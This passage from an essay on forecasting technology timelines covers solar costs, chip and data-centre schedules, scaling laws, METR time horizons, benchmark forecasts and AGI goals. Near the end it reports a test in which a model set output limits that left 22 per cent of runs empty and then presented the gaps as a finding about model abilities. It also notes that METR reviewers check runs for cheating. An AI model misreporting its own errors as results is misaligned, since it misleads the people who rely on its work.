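or in 2024. Suppose the real trend turns out to be 0.08 a year. The wait is then 13.7 years, a slip ratio of 1.25. At 0.12 a year it is 9.2 years, a slip ratio of 0.83. In general the slip ratio is simply the trend the forecaster assumed divided by the trend that occurred. Equal errors in the trend don't give equal errors in the date. Here the slower trend costs 2.7 years and the faster one saves only 1.8.

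The random shocks make a bigger difference. For solar panels a typical yearly shock was 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with. Eleven years ahead, the simple rule gives

0.15² × (11 + 11² ÷ 33) = 0.33

The square root is 0.57, which is nearly six years of progress at 0.10 a year. Including the carry-over between years raises this to nearly eight. With the carry-over included, the model gave about a one in six chance that panels would cost a third of their 2013 price or less by the end of 2018, an even chance by 2024 and a five in six chance by 2037. So even with 33 years of good data and a famously steady trend, a forecaster could say only that panels would probably reach that price between 2019 and 2037.

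It is tempting to think that fast-moving technologies are easier to date, because they rush past any target. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Dividing the typical shock by the trend shows how many years of progress one ordinary surprise is worth:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical shock (log cost) | Shock in years of progress |
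|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| American cars | 8% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| DRAM memory | 36% | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | 4 |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than any other cost in the study, but by this measure its dates were harder to predict than those for the cost of cars. Transistors were the easiest to predict, which may be one reason people expect trends to be more reliable than they are for most technologies.

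### Solar power beats its target

In 2011 the US Department of Energy launched the SunShot Initiative to make unsubsidised solar electricity competitive with other sources by 2020. For large power plants this meant 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, down from 28 cents in 2010 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump makes progress on Obama solar goals three years ahead of schedule*. On 12 September 2017 the department announced that the industry had met this target, mostly because hardware had become cheaper (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal*, 2017). Counted from the start of 2011, the slip ratio is about 0.67. The department set the target and paid for research, but private companies built the panels and plants.

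The long-run trend in panel prices would have given a later date than either the target or the result:

ln(28 ÷ 6) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 15 years

or 2025. Panels are only part of a plant, and the rest had been getting cheaper more slowly, so a forecast for the whole plant would probably have been later still. Instead, the cost of electricity from large plants fell by about 20 per cent a year. The officials who chose 2020 were betting on a faster fall than the record supported, and they turned out to be too cautious.

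Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot's $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* explains that the department's figure assumes no subsidies and the average climate of Kansas City, so developers in sunnier places were already bidding less. SunShot had not yet met its other targets. Solar power cost 16 cents on homes and 11 cents on commercial buildings, while Wagman (2017), in *SunShot Price Targets Are Hit Three Years Early*, lists 2020 targets of 10 and 8 cents. The home figure also casts some doubt on Nagy and colleagues' forecast of 6 cents in 2020. The cost would have had to fall by a quarter in three years just to reach 12 cents, the top of their range, though they may have counted costs slightly differently from the department.

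### Trends against experts

A forecaster could ask experts on the technology instead of extrapolating trends. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. They took experts' forecasts for 2019 from earlier surveys, made their own with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using data available at the time, and compared both with actual costs.

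The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Their ranges also contained the actual cost much more often, because the experts had been overconfident. But both approaches forecast costs that were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policy and growing markets changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the five overestimates are closer to one surprise than to five. The forecasts also reached at most ten years ahead. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' warning that six related technologies can't show that models usually forecast better than experts.

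Experts on wind power made the same kind of error. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell far faster than experts had predicted in 2015, and that by 2020 the experts had roughly halved the costs they expected for 2050. These insiders had been too pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Some people may also forget to look at the trend. The research group Epoch AI suggests this as one reason forecasters underestimated AI's progress on a cybersecurity test.

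Experts have also been too optimistic about some green technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasters with strong track records in other fields did somewhat better but were still far too optimistic. There was hardly a trend to extend for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, because they lacked the decades of mass production that solar panels and wind turbines had behind them by the time experts underrated them.

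### How past forecasts turned out

Most technology forecasts predict when something will happen rather than what it will cost. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on the accuracy of such forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the length of time being forecast clearly mattered. Quantitative forecasts were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert panels were best at predicting whether it would.

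A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the announced wait, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Even so, only 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 per cent of longer ones. The solar example shows how hard this standard is to meet. Panels would have had to reach a third of their 2013 price between about 7.7 and 14.3 years later, and Farmer and Lafond's model put the chance of that at roughly one in three.

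The drop to 14 per cent is a little surprising. With a steady trend, good and bad years partly cancel out, so the error in the date grows more slowly than the wait. Distant forecasts should therefore do slightly better when the allowed error is a percentage of the wait. Either most of the long-range forecasts had no steady trend behind them or the trends did not continue.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the usual view that insiders are too optimistic. But they studied forecasters in general, not just builders. Events that still haven't happened have no arrival date, and if the study left them out, many of the worst cases of optimism would be missing.

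Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including one novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

Kott and Perconti's test was easier, though. A forecast passed if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, at least as a fully tested system. Something that arrived in 2001 counted as much as something that arrived in 2019, so the test measured whether technologies arrived more than when. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* adds that neither this study nor Fye and colleagues'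 has a convincing baseline, so it is hard to tell skilful forecasts from easy ones.

Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons between studies. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, computing and communications, but only 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. They cite an earlier review by Richard Albright of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others. He thought this was because computing already had steady trends in cost and capability by 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most, but they could not explain why from their data.

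### What level does the use need?

A steady trend can be used to predict when a technology will reach a given level of whatever the trend measures. It can be used to predict when the technology will be ready for a particular use only if somebody knows what level that use needs.

*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to rockets. Launching a kilogram into orbit now costs about $3,800, and if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year, the cost should fall to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040. A company that would be profitable at $300 a kilogram can plan around 2040, with the usual wide margin of error. If its planners don't know whether they need $300 or $30, the date could be 2040 or some 13 years later, even if the trend holds exactly. Launch costs also began to fall faster around 2010, so a forecast using only earlier data would have given later dates for every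 cost level.

SunShot had a version of this problem because it aimed to make solar power competitive, and its officials had to guess what price would do that. They chose 6 cents. In *The SunShot Initiative*, the Department of Energy set a goal of 3 cents for 2030, which it expected to make solar cheaper than most power from fossil fuels. That implies that 6 cents had not done so. The price that solar power has to beat also depends on the price of gas and, because panels produce nothing at night, on the cost of storage.

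Reaching a particular price or level of performance may not be enough to make some uses possible. The Human Genome Project's leaders could aim for a $1,000 genome, but they could not have used the price per base to predict when doctors could use genomes to treat heart disease, because the biology was still unknown.

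## The parts of AI development that run to a schedule

Companies that build AI models can put dates on much of their work. They buy chips from a supplier that releases new ones every year and install them in data centres that contractors put up one building at a time. Before they finish training a model, they can also estimate how well it will predict text. The chips have been released closest to their announced dates. Forecasts of what the models would be able to do have often been far off, usually because outsiders expected too little.

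### Nvidia's yearly chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would release new chips every year and showed a roadmap to 2027.

| Chips | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2024 | volume shipments began between November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | earned most of Nvidia's AI revenue by early January 2026 |
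| Rubin | 2026 | first shipments by October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | not yet due |

Blackwell came closest to missing its schedule. A design flaw made too many of the first chips defective, and fixing it delayed Nvidia by about three months. The next generation, Blackwell Ultra, went more smoothly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that one of its chips, the B300, was already bringing in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, so Nvidia must have shipped it in quantity during 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin, though it had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July. Counted from June 2024, Rubin's slip ratio is at most 0.93.

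Nvidia's yearly plan works much like the chip industry's old roadmap. Nvidia doesn't manufacture its own chips, so the factories, the memory makers and the firms that build racks and cooling systems must all be ready at the same time, and a public date lets them coordinate. But Nvidia alone sets these dates and can choose ones it expects to meet. It also doesn't attempt a new manufacturing process every year. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra both used a refinement of the process behind its 2022 chips, and only Rubin moved to a newer one. A new process made Intel's 10 nm chips four years late.

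A first shipment is also an easy target to meet. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expects customers to install only a fraction of their Rubin Ultra systems in 2028 and most of them in 2029, two years after the date on the roadmap. He thinks such gaps are normal because Nvidia must tell outside customers its plans earlier than a company like Google, which designs chips for itself.

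### Data centres, one building at a time

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme the company announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. In March 2025, the site's developer, Crusoe, said it expected to have power in the first two buildings by mid-2025 and in six more by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power is running at large sites like this one, measured in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell.

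| Date | Running at Abilene (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2025 | none |
| 26 September 2025 | 130,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | 250,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | 510,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 1 million (projected in June 2026) |

The first two buildings were up to three months late, depending on whether "power" meant working computers or just electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* noted that when the site had reached about half its planned size, using 412 megawatts, the last four buildings had roofs but workers were still fitting them out. If those four started up on 1 November as projected, the slip ratio for the whole site is about 1.3.

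Crusoe still built quickly. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first two buildings were running twelve months after their walls started to go up, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. This was partly because the work can be split up, as the work of sequencing the genome was. Crews can fit out one building while others pour the foundations of the next, and the computers in a finished building can run even if another building is late.

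In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Prometheus, a data centre of more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), would come online in 2026. Part of it was running by October 2025, and by late May 2026 it had computing capacity equivalent to 760,000 H100 chips, more than any other site Epoch AI tracked. Meta therefore met its date if "online" means partly running, but the full gigawatt took longer. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating site in the world, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts of computing equipment, so Prometheus was still below a gigawatt by that measure. It may have been closer if Zuckerberg was also counting the power for cooling.

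Stargate as a whole has much further to go. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Elliot Stewart* page put its operating capacity at 0.3 gigawatts, all in Abilene, and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Reaching that by the end of 2029 would require capacity to grow about 2.5-fold every year. Epoch AI concluded that there was enough time, but noted that OpenAI had already pulled out of an extension at Abilene and that Lordstown, Ohio, where another site is under construction, had banned further data centres. Bloomberg reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Oracle had delayed some of the sites it is building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of workers and materials.

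The overall reliability of data centre dates depends on which projects one counts. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate estimated as many as half the projects due that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction in February, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, replied that Sightline mainly tracked large, publicly announced projects, many by inexperienced developers, and that nearly all the projects it flagged never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

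Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite evidence that sites already under construction for companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI would be more than three months late. The companies denied this. Announced dates for data centres seem unreliable until construction starts. After that, projects often run several months late but rarely several years.

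### Money spent before the results

AI companies commit to chips and buildings before they know what the models will earn, much as Pfizer converted factories before it knew whether its vaccine worked. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023.

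This buying has produced a fairly steady trend. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. A forecaster who mistook the 2023 surge for the long-term trend would have expected quarterly sales to multiply by 36 in two years. At 2.5-fold a year, they multiply by about six in that time and take 3.9 years to multiply by 36, a slip ratio of almost 2.

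Growth in the total stock of computing power is slowing too. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page gives 2.6-fold for the most recent year. This is expected, because a stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it.

Spending can't keep rising at this pace indefinitely. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or slow their spending. Governments shared the risk of paying early for vaccines in 2020, but these companies and their investors carry most of the risk themselves, so a disappointing year for revenue could delay data centres that have no technical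 problems.

### Predicting a training run

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Engineers judge pretraining by the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next)

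A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as they spend more computing power, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The relationship is called a scaling law:

loss = floor + a ÷ (computing power)^b

Researchers predict a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, with the formula loss = floor + aC^−b, where C is computing power. The floor is the loss that would remain for any model because some of the text is unpredictable, and researchers estimate a and b from small models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues left out the floor and put b at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

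OpenAI used such a law for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to its technical report, the company fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the main run began, it predicted the final loss on a collection of its own code, without using any partial results. The prediction was very accurate. Fermi had worked in much the same way with his small stacks of graphite and uranium.

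OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were fairly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 Technical Report that other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing steadily worse on one reasoning test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

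None of these predictions included a date. A builder can get one for the end of a run from the size of the data centre:

seconds = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. This is about as predictable as AI development gets, since the builder knows beforehand how long the run will last and, from scaling laws, roughly what loss it will reach. The builder still has to allow for breakdowns and for the second stage of training, which scaling laws don't describe.

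### When better methods change the trend

A scaling law holds for one method of training. When researchers improve the method, the same computing power gives a lower loss or a more useful model, and the old law no longer applies.

Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such improvements have contributed more than extra computing power to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of everyone else's, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. By the formula above, the half of Abilene that was running in May 2026 could in principle do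 10²⁶ operations in about six days. A forecaster who assumed that better models required bigger data centres would have expected them later than they arrived.

Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster than its old trend. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one, a slip ratio of 0.14 for a forecast that extended the old trend. The new rate is based on less than a year of models, so it may not last either.

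Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out much of what users care about. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning.

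Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still improved over time, at about half the rate of the best downloadable models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

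Methods and computing power are also hard to separate, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic finding out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result. Abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the gain to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. He uses a model in which

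progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles its computers, progress doubles. Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computers as its researchers became more productive. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, while METR attributes 80 per cent.

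Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic's own estimate, a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, given six weeks before the report, was closer than the outside ones. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli borrowed, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

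### How long a task can a model do?

METR also maintains the trend that people most often extend to predict AI's abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets the figure:

1. Skilled professionals do the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
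2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

where s describes how sharply success falls off with length. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance is a half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knew the project would often be quicker.

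In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The table extends the 27 hours at that rate and at two slower ones. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months.

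| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 272 hours | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 5 months | 142 hours | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | 89 hours | June 2028 | July 2030 |

In one year the horizon grows tenfold at the fastest rate and about fivefold at the middle one. The date when it reaches a working month differs by less than four months between the two rates, but the date when it reaches a working year differs by almost nine. An error in today's measurement matters less. If the true horizon were half the measured 27 hours, every date would slip by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the fastest rate.

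METR's measurements have become less certain. By May 2026 it was warning that its older tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks, so the 27-hour figure and the one-hour figure from March 2025 come from different sets of tasks.

With that caution, METR's November 2026 figure can be compared with earlier forecasts. A one-hour horizon in March 2025, doubling every seven months as in the original trend, would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came much closer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls that the best model at the start of 2026 had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she guessed 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. She soon decided that 24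 was too low, though the November figure is only slightly higher.

Another early 2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR's rate was a doubling every 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold a year.

The trend covers tasks that a computer can grade. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where success is quick to check, so the steady doubling may not help much in predicting when models will become good at choosing what to research.

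### Tests that fell within months

AI models have very quickly reached high scores on some tests that researchers designed to stay difficult. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026.

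ARC-AGI-3 was solved even faster. It consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 had been out for only eight months before that, so people had little time to forecast it. Dated predictions are better recorded for MATH, a set of school competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software.

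| When | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | paid forecasters | MATH: 12.7% by June 2022, 52% by June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| 2022 | forecasters with strong records | 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | achieved in July 2025 |
| 2022 | AI specialists | 8.6% chance of the same | achieved in July 2025 |
| November 2024 | Terence Tao, mathematician | FrontierMath: will hold out for at least several years | Tier 4 nearly solved in September 2026 |
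| November 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | SWE-bench: probably 90% in a year | about 81% in November 2025 |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified: 87% by the start of 2026 | about 81% |

Outside forecasters expected slower progress than models made on all three mathematics tests. Forecasters in 2021 expected models to take almost four years to solve half of the MATH problems, but models took less than one, a slip ratio of about 0.2. Tao made his forecast before Tier 4 existed, and models nearly finished that harder set within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, found that the AI specialists were less wrong than the general forecasters, but both groups thought the Olympiad result very unlikely.

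Amodei, the only builder in the table, was slightly too early. So was *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a forecast by outsiders using a trend. The paper compares six methods on past data and chooses one that predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then its test score from that rating. The 87 per cent forecast was for a model with the best available software around it. The forecast for a model with only basic tools was 54 per cent, which turned out to be much too low.

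These examples probably exaggerate how much outsiders underestimate progress, because people look up old forecasts when AI masters a test surprisingly fast. Two forecasts for one programming test are also weak evidence that builders and trends predict progress too early. Still, a newer, more general measure is consistent with the mathematics results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of many tests, above what the recent trend predicted, though they stress that this is a single data point.

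GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. As with IBM's qubits, the specification matters, because a forecast that models would solve ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 is right or wrong depending on which setup the forecaster meant.

Percentage scores also make progress look more sudden than it may be. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so nobody can tell from a score whether a model has improved a lot or a little. If most of a test's problems are about equally hard, a modest improvement lets a model solve nearly all of them at once. The score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs within months, so a forecaster who watches only the score has almost no trend to extend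 until the climb has begun.

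## Human-level AI as a dated goal

The heads of AI companies also give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. These dates are harder to check than the release date of a chip, because each company promises something a little different.

| When | Who | What they expected or aimed for | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | human-level AI | around 2028 | not yet due |
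| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for days or weeks | late 2026 or early 2027 | met in mathematics, doubtful elsewhere |
| March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI with all the mental abilities people have | in five to ten years | not yet due |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | an AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced success on 6 September |
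| October 2025 | Sam Altman | an AI researcher | March 2028 | not yet due |

Altman's two dates are the most useful to examine because one has already passed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said in a livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described both as goals and wrote the same day that OpenAI "may totally fail" at them. News reports often treated these rather cautious targets as forecasts.

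### The research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The slip ratio is 0.93, with the planned period running from the livestream on 28 October 2025 to the end of September 2026.

OpenAI defined an intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Altman's sentence in the livestream had left "intern-level" undefined. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. It also pointed out that the definition leaves a lot to people, who choose the task and direct the work.

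Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

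The success figures are more informative. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, since an intern also needs help, but the tasks in the definition are several times longer than these.

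Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured a time horizon of 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, which fits "a few days". But models succeed only half the time at that length, and the measurement comes from tasks that a computer can mostly grade. OpenAI probably met its target as most people would have understood it in 2025, but the target was easy to meet because OpenAI left it vague.

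### Nobody to certify the finish

No regulator or similar authority decides whether a system is AGI. By contrast, Pfizer needed regulators to agree that its vaccine worked, and Kennedy could not have announced a Moon landing that had not happened. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify who would measure that or how.

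When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The newsletter's writers had tested the model before launch but did not feel qualified to judge his claim. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that two months later Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, called Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means the model is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

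The name of the goal is changing too. OpenAI now writes more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suspected that this was the company's "new AGI".

A vague definition of human-level AI matters less if progress is fast. If AI meets the easiest definition in 2027 and the hardest in 2029, the choice of definition changes the date by only two years. Companies can also have outsiders judge whether they have reached the goal. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft provided for a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors can publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. They could also decide whether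 OpenAI has met its March 2028 target, but nobody has given them that job.

### Tests of real work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary tasks from the organisation, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by hand against the standard they would apply to an employee. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over.

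In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65 per cent on average. Hong and colleagues regard that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

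When Epoch tested six newer models in November, none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

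So a forecaster who knew both models' index scores in advance could still have been badly wrong about which was more useful to Epoch. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a few weeks while OpenAI's did not change.

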